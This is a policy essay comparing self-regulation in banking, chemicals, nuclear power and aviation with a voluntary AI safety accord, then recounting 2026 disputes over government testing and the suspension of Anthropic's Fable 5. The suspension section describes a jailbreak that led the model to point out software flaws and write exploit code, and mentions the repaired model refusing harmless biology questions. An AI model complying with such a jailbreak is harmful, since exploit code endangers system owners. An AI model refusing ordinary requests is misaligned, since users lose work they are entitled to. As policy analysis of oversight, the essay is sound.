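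A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, known as capital, so that it can absorb losses without failing. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the big economies, first set international capital rules in 1988. The rules sorted loans into a few broad categories, each with a fixed capital requirement, which gave banks a reason to pick the riskiest, highest-paying loans in each category. Under the next version, Basel II, large banks could use their own statistical models to estimate the risk of each loan, once a supervisor had approved the models.

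The main number these models produce is the probability that a borrower will default within a year. A formula turns it into a risk weight, and the bank needs capital equal to 8% of the loan multiplied by that weight. For a typical company loan with a default probability of 1%, the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019) gives a weight of 92.32%, so a bank that lends €100 million needs about €7.4 million of capital. If its model puts the probability at 0.5%, the weight falls to 69.61% and the bank needs about €5.6 million. Though the borrower is the same, the lower estimate frees enough capital to support another €33 million of similar lending. The weights rise steeply at low probabilities and then level off, so a bank gains most from optimistic estimates on its safest loans. Cutting an estimate from 3% to 2.5% would free only about €0.5 million.

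Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied how German banks used this freedom. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 adopted their own models, and those 45 made about half the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank had some loans under the new rules and others awaiting approval. The bank estimated default probabilities for both groups, but only the estimates for approved portfolios affected its capital. The economists could therefore compare two banks' estimates for the same company in the same year when only one of them affected capital. The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower.

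The banks' estimates of default risk were also too low. For the quarter of model-based loans that looked safest, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted. The banks had to hold €1.9 of capital for every €100 of these loans, while the actual default rate implied €6.1. Across all the model-based loans, using actual default rates would have raised the required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

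The data cover 2008 to 2012, which includes a recession, when models built on earlier years tend to look too optimistic. But the same banks' estimates for loans still waiting for approval were about right or slightly too pessimistic. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, 8.8% on average compared with 7.9%, which suggests they had a fair idea of the real risk. The banks with the least capital to spare gave the lowest risk estimates for the same borrower.

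Behn and colleagues don't call this fraud. When an existing loan moved to the new rules, its risk estimate didn't change. The gap was wider for loans made after the rules took effect, perhaps because staff no longer had a reason to record unfavourable impressions of a borrower. A model that was good when a supervisor approved it could therefore be unreliable two years later, even if nobody had altered it. AI developers face a similar temptation when they judge whether a model has crossed one of their own safety thresholds.

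Regulators responded by limiting the models. Under a 2017 revision, a bank that uses its own models must count total risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5% of what the standard method would give. The Basel Committee's current rulebook still lets approved banks use their own estimates.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% ten years earlier, and most people didn't distinguish between companies. The industry's American trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contain more than 100 management practices, covering areas such as pollution, emergency planning and transport. The codes set no targets for results, so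 a company that had promised to reduce waste could choose how much.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe weak enforcement. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association had not expelled any company for falling short, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

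King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked by using the toxic-release reports that American plants must file with the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and products. The data cover 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Dirtier firms were more likely to be members. Members also cut their emissions more slowly than non-members, although the difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for fixed differences between firms. The safest reading is that membership didn't speed up improvement. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half in the same period, so anyone who looked only at the members might well have concluded that the programme worked.

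A fair objection to this work, raised in a later study, is that the more careful version of the test is imprecise because few firms joined or left during the period. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. For example, pressure on a firm's New Jersey plant might lead the firm to join, but it shouldn't directly change pollution at its Louisiana plant. They studied 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and again found no reduction. In some versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution rose by 7% to 9% relative to similar non-members.

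Membership appears to have reduced accidents, in contrast to its effect on pollution. The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method gave only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but both methods found a reduction. The contrast with pollution makes sense because routine emissions mostly harm other people, whereas an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, so advice on preventing one is worth taking even if nobody checks.

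The association made certification by an outside body compulsory in 2005, which should have helped if weak checking was the problem. Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared 1,136 member and non-member plants between 1996 and 2010 in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, and found no significant effect on accidents. This is a reason to doubt that the Accord's external auditors will improve safety by themselves. However, the certifiers checked companies' management systems, and auditors who tested for actual dangers might do better.

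The programme did benefit the companies. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others after the industry formed its new institution. Since members hadn't cut pollution any faster than non-members, they may have gained a better reputation than they had earned.

Responsible Care is one of many voluntary environmental programmes. *Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Coglianese and Borck, 2009) reviews the research on why organisations join them and what they achieve. Studies that detect an effect generally find a small one, and the programmes that work best have regulatory threats and community pressure behind them. Often nobody can tell whether a programme had any effect. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency's Performance Track programme recognised companies with good environmental records. According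 to Coglianese's *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, the agency never collected figures on how non-members' emissions were changing, so it couldn't show that members had done anything they wouldn't have done anyway.

### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, investigators found that the industry had focused on complying with a vast body of rules instead of on safety, and that federal inspectors often made no independent checks. That December, the companies that owned American reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They had realised that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them, and they also had to help pay for each other's accidents under the nuclear insurance system.

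INPO sends teams to each plant roughly every two years. The teams include experienced staff on loan from other plants, who watch operators at work and know from their own jobs where people take shortcuts. Each plant gets a grade from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the reports confidential, but the companies' chief executives learn each other's grades at a yearly meeting, and few want the lowest one. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the federal regulator, points out that membership is voluntary in theory, but a plant that refused INPO's inspections would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

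A company that ignored a bad grade from INPO risked intervention by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has far more power. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its assessments to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of the cases. In 1987 the NRC closed Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then criticised the owner's management in a letter to its board, and the company's chairman and president left in 1988.

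The main study, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, draws on well over 100 interviews. It describes safety practices before the accident as appalling and credits INPO with much of the improvement afterwards. The operating figures are consistent with that. American reactors ran at about 56% of their capacity in 1980 and 88% in 2000, and no American commercial reactor has had another meltdown. But owners also had commercial reasons to run their plants better, particularly once some states opened their electricity markets to competition. Because every operator joined INPO at the same time, researchers can't make the comparison between members and non-members that they made in the chemical industry.

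Critics thought the regulator relied too much on operators' assurances. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that investigates government agencies, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that one or more plants had not carried out, with at least 62 plants affected. The NRC had declared some of these issues resolved as early as 1978. Neither body noticed the damage behind the worst near miss of the following years. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving about a centimetre of metal to hold in the pressure.

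The NRC and INPO still work closely together. They jointly produced the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), the official American account of nuclear safety for other governments. That probably makes the report better informed but less independent.

### Airline safety data and the Boeing 737 MAX

US airlines share accident and incident data with each other and with their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Bozin's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team* traces the arrangement to January 1997, when the airlines' trade association, Boeing and the main pilots' union formed a joint safety group. In April 1998 the FAA announced a programme with the same partners to cut the fatal accident rate by 80% by 2007, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The resulting Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) studies past accidents, ranks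 the causes by how many deaths they caused, and agrees on remedies that airlines and manufacturers adopt voluntarily.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) needed a common measure of danger, so it counts each accident by the share of people on board who died. A crash that kills everyone counts as one planeload, and one that kills a tenth of them counts as 0.1. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents as 13.9 planeloads. Airlines also pool flight data and voluntary employee reports of mistakes and near misses. Employees generally aren't punished for honest errors they report, because otherwise they would stop reporting them.

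The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that fatality risk fell 83% between 1998 and 2008. Crashes are so rare that such a figure has to average several years. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* records one death in 1998, 531 in 2001, the year of the September 11 attacks, and three in 2008. Deaths averaged about 159 a year from 1994 to 1998 and 18 a year from 2004 to 2008.

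It is harder to judge how much credit CAST deserves. NHTSA (2016), the American road safety agency, attributes the fall to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Werfelman (2024), in *Steady Improvement*, reports that the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has roughly halved every ten years for five decades. At that pace the risk in 2008 would have been half that of 1998, but it was about a sixth, so CAST may have added to an already strong trend. Flying's *Have FAA/Industry Safety Efforts Worked?* reports that a sister committee for general aviation, which is mostly private flying, saw no significant improvement. General aviation has no small group of large companies that can change training and equipment for everyone.

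FAA inspectors also check that airlines have considered the risks CAST identifies, and can step up surveillance of an airline that hasn't. But shared data help only if somebody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near an airport outside Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of more than 15,000 occasions since October 2021 when helicopters and airliners had come close around the same airport.

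The FAA shared a different job with Boeing, and the results were far worse. Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the FAA must certify that the design is safe. It has long delegated much of the detailed checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf while the company pays their salaries. They know the design well, and the FAA could never hire enough engineers to replace them.

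The 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017, had new software that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing rated a failure of this system as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. That rating allowed the system to depend on a single sensor. An early safety analysis for the FAA described software that could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, but the final version could repeatedly move it by 2.5 degrees. Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down the change, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per plane if pilots needed simulator training.

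Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after faulty sensor readings triggered the software, and 346 people died. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Congress had by then tightened the rules on delegation but kept the practice. The FAA must now approve each new employee that a manufacturer chooses for this work.

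Boeing took part in both arrangements, so the difference between them can't be explained by one industry being more responsible than the other. CAST deals mostly with problems that have already appeared on ordinary flights, and airlines lose little by fixing them. The certification work dealt with a new product with no record, and a worse rating would have reduced Boeing's sales and delayed the product.

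### What is different about AI

The table compares these arrangements with the White House Accord.

| Arrangement | Who held the information | Who could punish | Could companies see each other's failures? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' own risk models | The banks; supervisors saw and approved the models | Bank supervisors | No | Reported risk too low; €34.7 billion too little capital in Germany |
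| Responsible Care | The companies, though the law made them report toxic releases | The trade association, which expelled nobody | Partly, at members' meetings | Pollution fell no faster than at non-members; probably fewer accidents |
| INPO | The plants and INPO's inspectors | The NRC; insurers | Yes, chief executives learned every plant's grade | Better-run plants, but no comparison group |
| CAST | Airlines, their employees and the FAA | The FAA | Mostly as pooled data | Fatality risk fell faster than its long-run trend |
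| Boeing's certification work | Boeing | The FAA; prosecutors after the crashes | No | 346 deaths |
| The Accord | The developers and, in future, their auditors | Nobody, under the Accord itself | No | No record yet |

The Accord looks most like Responsible Care. Both set out procedures without requiring particular results, and neither has a penalty that anyone is likely to use. The Accord includes outside audits from the start, which Responsible Care added only after 15 years, but there is only weak evidence that audits alone made chemical plants safer. For the Accord to work more like INPO, the companies would have to show each other their auditors' findings, and a regulator would need the power to act on the worst ones.

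This should be easier in a small group of companies, because each would notice if another were cheating. King and Lenox count the small number of firms among the reasons for INPO's success. But they note that regulation reduced competition between the electricity companies, so a plant manager could help another plant without losing customers to it. AI developers compete for the same customers, staff and investors, and a description of what went wrong in one company's training run could be useful to its rivals. Antitrust law adds to their reluctance to share such information.

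AI also has no long record of accidents to learn from. Even after the improvements of the 1990s, CAST had 65 accidents to analyse, and it could also use data from millions of uneventful flights. German supervisors could check the banks' models against more than 1,000 defaults a year. Nobody has a comparable record for checking a developer's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, so an estimate as optimistic as the German banks' could go undetected for years. AI companies do have smaller incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and pooling reports of these would be the nearest equivalent to what airlines do.

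Frontier AI improves so quickly that the existing record is less useful for judging new models. A German bank had to use a risk model internally for at least three years before a supervisor would approve it for setting capital requirements. At the pace METR measured in 2026, the length of task that AI models can complete would double ten times in three years, growing about a thousandfold. Lessons from last year's models may still apply to this year's, as lessons about pilot fatigue apply to a new aircraft, but nobody should assume so. In this respect, releasing a frontier model is more like certifying a new aircraft design than running an airline. With a new model or a new aircraft design, the company also knows far more than the officials, and a delay costs it sales.

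The other industries also had a measure of harm that everyone accepted, even if companies sometimes misreported it. Regulators can count loan defaults and measure toxic releases in pounds. AI has no common unit for the risk that a model will help somebody build a weapon, and each developer sets its own threshold. Without a shared unit, officials can't rank developers the way INPO ranks plants, and nobody can tell whether the companies in a voluntary scheme are improving faster than those outside it. Governments could still avoid the mistake the Environmental Protection Agency made with Performance Track by collecting the same test results from signatories and non-signatories before the Accord's controls take effect.

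Government testers have an advantage that bank supervisors and aviation officials lacked, because they can run the model themselves, as often as their budgets allow, instead of relying on the company's calculations. The FAA couldn't crash 737s to see how pilots would react, but the British institute could test GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated network a dozen times for a few thousand dollars. That works for hacking, where success is easy to recognise. For dangers that testers can't safely stage, such as a biological attack, officials would still depend heavily on the developer's judgement, as the FAA depended on Boeing's.

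## What can go wrong between government and industry?

Officials who test frontier AI depend on developers even more than the FAA depended on Boeing, since in the United States they need a company's permission to see an unreleased model. That can make them reluctant to criticise those companies. But a government also controls export licences and contracts, and it can use these against a company that has been cooperating. Both problems arose in the United States in 2026.

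### How testers come to depend on companies

Regulatory capture can happen without bribes if government testers soften their findings to keep access to models. Suppose a tester finds a worrying flaw a week before a model's launch. If she demands a delay, the company may give her less time with its next model, and no federal law prevents this. If she describes the flaw mildly, she keeps her access and the company may fix it anyway. Each mild description is a sensible choice, but after a few years her reports may contain no clear warnings. Private evaluators are in the same position. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI can limit what outside evaluators see and can stop using them.

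Testers also need computing power and staff who understand the models, and most people with that understanding work for developers or might like to. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises to assign engineers to work beside government evaluators, give the evaluators "a significant compute allocation", and contribute tests and tools that officials can use on the whole industry. Each of these would improve the testing, but the government would then be judging Anthropic's models with Anthropic's staff and computers, and judging its competitors partly with Anthropic's tests.

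Officials can hardly refuse help from industry, because their budgets are small. When METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, it used $400,000 worth of tokens. CAISI, the American testing centre, has a yearly budget of $10 million, so 25 investigations of that size would leave nothing for salaries.

### CAISSI in November 2026

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. The centre's budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

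In April, the White House asked the centre's director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign only days after he had started. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, has been acting director since.

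In June, Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they put Trump's executive order into effect. They also told it to take down its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Some results on Chinese models still came out over the summer, but by August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

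The pressure on the centre came from the White House, so this isn't capture in the usual sense. The AI companies had mostly been on its side, and OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's powers. That support is ambiguous, because under OpenAI's plan the centre could only recommend changes to a model, but a company that wanted no scrutiny would have kept quiet. Still, a tester controlled by politicians can end up serving the industry if those politicians want fast releases. The critics in AP's story fear that officials will alter or mute the centre's findings for that reason. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, had warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment.

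Others think that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Test results are indeed more useful if they reach the people who decide what to do about a model. Britain's institute also sits inside a government department and still publishes its results, so whom the centre reports to probably matters less than whether it publishes. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, links the two, telling the AP that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

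### Should rivals be allowed to cooperate on safety?

Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices or to restrict output, and a court could treat some safety cooperation as such an agreement. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried to add an exemption to the defence bill. On 23 July, members of both chambers had introduced a separate bill on antitrust law and sharing information about frontier model risks, with five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors in the House, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026).

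Companies might want to share technical warnings, such as a new method of bypassing safeguards. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 statement by the two federal antitrust agencies that sharing technical data on cyber threats was unlikely to cause legal problems. The statement didn't cover information about prices, output or business plans. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who used to hold that job, said that genuine safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

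Companies might also agree to slow down, as Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged in September. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a court could treat such a deal as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and existing legal protections would cover it only in part. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for safety measures, as PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports. But *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would be protecting themselves from newcomers.

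Senator Josh Hawley rejected the idea outright at his hearing on 30 September. According to MeriTalk, he objected to the exemption, to the companies writing their own rules and to any further "colluding".

His objection is strong against a slowdown that the companies run themselves. They would choose the pace, save money on training and face less competition, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether safety was the real reason. The objection is much weaker against sharing a list of jailbreaks, which the existing guidance may already allow. If a slowdown is necessary, a government could order every developer to slow down, and then no company would need permission to collude, but the order would require a statute. A smaller step would be an exemption that expires after a year or two and covers only published agreements that officials have approved.

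### Eighteen days in June

Trump's executive order of 2 June specified that its testing scheme should not be interpreted as a licence. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less filtered Mythos 5 to a limited group of organisations that defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then got Fable 5 to point out several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy did so that day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning,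 according to The Decoder.

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but it refused. At about 5:20 pm the Commerce Department sent its letter requiring a licence for any foreign user, and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. The order covered foreigners living in America, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone.

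On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The two sides disagreed about nearly everything except the dates.

| | The administration's account | Anthropic's account |
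|---|---|---|
| What Amazon found | A way round the guardrails that could make a cyber weapon usable | A narrow trick, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws |
| The danger | Serious until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks | A few minor flaws, already known, that other public models could also find |
| The evidence | The government's own assessment, which it hasn't published | Only a verbal description on the day of the order |
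| Before the order | Officials asked for a repair or a withdrawal, and Amodei put the product ahead of safety | Government and outside testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards |

The administration's side comes mainly from Sacks's account, as described in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), and from an unnamed official in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. Anthropic's side comes from its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

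Anthropic later tested its claim about other models. Three weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and all eight it tested could write the same exploit code. The order had therefore removed an ability that anyone could still get elsewhere. Katie Moussouris, the specialist in reporting software flaws, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and called the government's response wildly disproportionate.

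The government had some reason to worry, though. Only the filters kept Fable 5's users from the hacking skill that had led Anthropic to withhold the unfiltered model. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if people could easily bypass the filters, the risk might be large enough to justify intervention in any other industry. Officials who hear of a hole in the filters can't know within a few hours how big it is, which could justify a pause of a few days. It doesn't explain why the pause lasted 18 days, or why officials published no reasons even afterwards.

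In July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied acting on a phone call and said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When asked who had done the evaluation, he named the testing centre, CAISI. Anthropic, however, says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if the centre changed its view after more testing, but outsiders can't check because its assessments are unpublished.

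### Did the Commerce Department have the power?

The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets the bureau immediately require a single company to get a licence, without public notice or comment. The bureau had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep American goods away from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

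The law firm Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The regulation is about particular countries, but the letter also covered a Canadian using Fable 5 for office work. Customers also never receive the model; they send it questions over the internet and get answers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau advised companies that remote use of cloud software isn't an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests many members thought the law didn't already cover it.

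Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply. A foreign company could train a copy of a model on its answers to huge numbers of questions, a practice called distillation, so access might amount to handing over the technology. But the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in America a finished program as an export, even though a patient engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that a model's dangerous answers are themselves controlled technology. That fits the government's worry better, but the letter restricted the models without mentioning particular answers.

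A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The Commerce Department lifted it a week later, which probably left the court little to decide, so the department can still try the same legal theory against another company.

### What the order did to customers and other developers

The ban cut off people who were trying to repair software. On 14 June more than 100 executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google asked the administration to lift it, complaining that it had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Anthropic's new filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless coding requests. Some users found that the returned model refused basic biology questions, *Fable’s Return and Fallout*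 reports.

Anthropic promised early access, engineers and computing time while it was trying to get its products back online. It had also filed for a stock market listing, which open hostility with the administration could have endangered (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government's pressure therefore produced an agreement that leaves government testers more dependent on the company than before.

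OpenAI was affected within two weeks. The White House asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, the first time American officials had requested such a limit before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI complied but wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default".

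No developer has openly stopped sharing models, although some people expected it. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the government more access, and six companies signed the Accord in September. A lawyer told Bloomberg Government, anonymously, that a company has little reason to volunteer for tests if it thinks they are inaccurate and may lead to drastic action. But Kessler had told Congress in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't use the voluntary route, so their continued participation is poor evidence that they trust the process. A company that fears the bureau will still hand over its model, but its engineers may be slower to mention a problem that the testers haven't noticed.

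The case could also discourage people who find flaws in other companies' models. Amazon reported a weakness to a business partner and then to the government, and two products became unavailable worldwide. A researcher who wants a flaw fixed quietly might now tell only the developer, while a competitor might go straight to the White House.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The June export order drew more suspicion because the government was already fighting Anthropic over its refusal to let its products be used for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's supply-chain designation barred the Defense Department and its partners from using the company's products. On 27 March a federal judge temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products, according to Defense One's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after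 US export-control order*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right about the company. That doesn't prove that Lutnick acted out of spite, but the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

The courts have since split. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. For now, a company that limits how the government uses its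 models can therefore lose government business for doing so.

### Protecting both sides

In June, the Commerce Department housed the testers, issued the order, negotiated the settlement and decided when it was satisfied. The NSA director's double role under Trump's executive order has the same weakness. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that Congress define each agency's job by statute and give CAISI the lead on evaluation. Ideally, a body other than CAISI would decide whether to block a model, because testers who had ordered a shutdown would have a motive to defend it.

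A legal right of access to models would remove testers' main reason to soften their reports, because a company could no longer retaliate by withholding its next model. If the law listed what developers had to show, it would protect them too, because officials would find it harder to demand staff and computing time in exchange for leaving a developer's products on the market.

Congress could also require the centre to publish a summary of every evaluation within, say, 90 days, and let it withhold details only if it explained why to the relevant committees. White House officials could then no longer silence the centre by instructing it not to publish. If this rule had already been in place, the public would know by now what the centre thought of Fable 5's safeguards.

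A fee on the largest developers, set in advance by Congress, could fund it. To match Britain's spending of roughly $80 million a year, the six signatories of the Accord would each pay about $13 million, a small sum compared with the hundreds of millions that the most expensive training runs cost. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. The fee shouldn't depend on test results or be open to negotiation with the developers, because that would recreate the dependence on them that the fee is meant to end.

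Rules on staff moves are harder to get right. The centre could keep new recruits away from their former employer's models for a year, much as California does with its auditors, and stop testers from joining a developer soon after judging its products. Long bans would drive away people it can barely attract at government salaries, so disclosure and a short waiting period are probably the most it can require. Published rules would also have helped the director who lost his job in April, because the White House could have told him which decisions to stay out of instead of asking him to resign. A fixed term would give a director some protection from the president, though courts might not enforce it.

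Finally, a company should get written reasons for an order that stops its product, and a quick way to challenge it. Six days after the June order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions about it, including what the evidence was, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). An agency could answer such questions in the order and put secret material in an annex for a judge. In emergencies, the law could let an order take effect at once but expire after ten days unless a judge extended it. Under that rule, the government would have had to defend its case against Fable 5 by 22 June. Days before the order, Amodei had asked for something similar, a power to block models based on outside assessments, with protection against favouritism.

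A judge would need a standard to apply. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft one for jailbreaks. It would score each method on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score close to zero on added ability. The criteria are sensible, but the companies they would apply to are writing them, so officials should set the scores that trigger action. Mayer Brown suggests the government could instead publish an export control with technical limits that apply to every developer.

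Any formal process will favour companies that can afford lawyers. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns that government review of releases could lead to capture, with only a few companies' models getting through. Congress could limit that by applying the process only to the most capable models, and by making the government prove its case instead of making each developer prove its model is safe.

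## How much innovation does each approach cost?

Legal fees are probably not the largest burden that government scrutiny places on a company that builds frontier AI. Companies also spend money on compliance, such as tests, paperwork and specialist staff, and may release products later. Some people decide against founding a company, and some projects inside existing companies never begin. Compliance spending and delays appear in company records, but nobody records the firms and projects that never started, so researchers have to estimate those losses by comparing places or periods with and without a rule.

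Oversight can also help innovation. A hospital may buy an AI system that it would otherwise distrust, and wider use gives developers more money for research. Clear rules also make it easier to plan and to attract investors. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) cites predictions that the EU AI Act could bring both trust and legal clarity. Michael Porter, a Harvard economist, argued in the 1990s that a well-designed environmental rule pushes companies to find cleaner methods, which may save them more than the rule costs. Later research on this idea, known as the Porter hypothesis, has found stronger evidence that rules lead companies to innovate than that the innovations pay for the rules.

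### What economists have measured

The largest estimate of lost products concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and developers then launched 47.2% fewer new ones. The number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year of launch fell nearly as much as the total, because developers can't predict which apps will do well. Using a model of how people choose apps, the paper estimates that users would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps beyond what they pay, not counting any gain in privacy.

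The comparison is the weak part of the study. GDPR protects Europeans wherever an app's developer is based, so it was hard to find apps that the law didn't affect. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control group and lacked a key variable, so it probably overestimated the number of apps that the law removed. The economists' survey of 650 German app developers in October 2019 gives more direct evidence. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in 11 had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Developers who had gone out of business couldn't answer, so the true shares may be higher.

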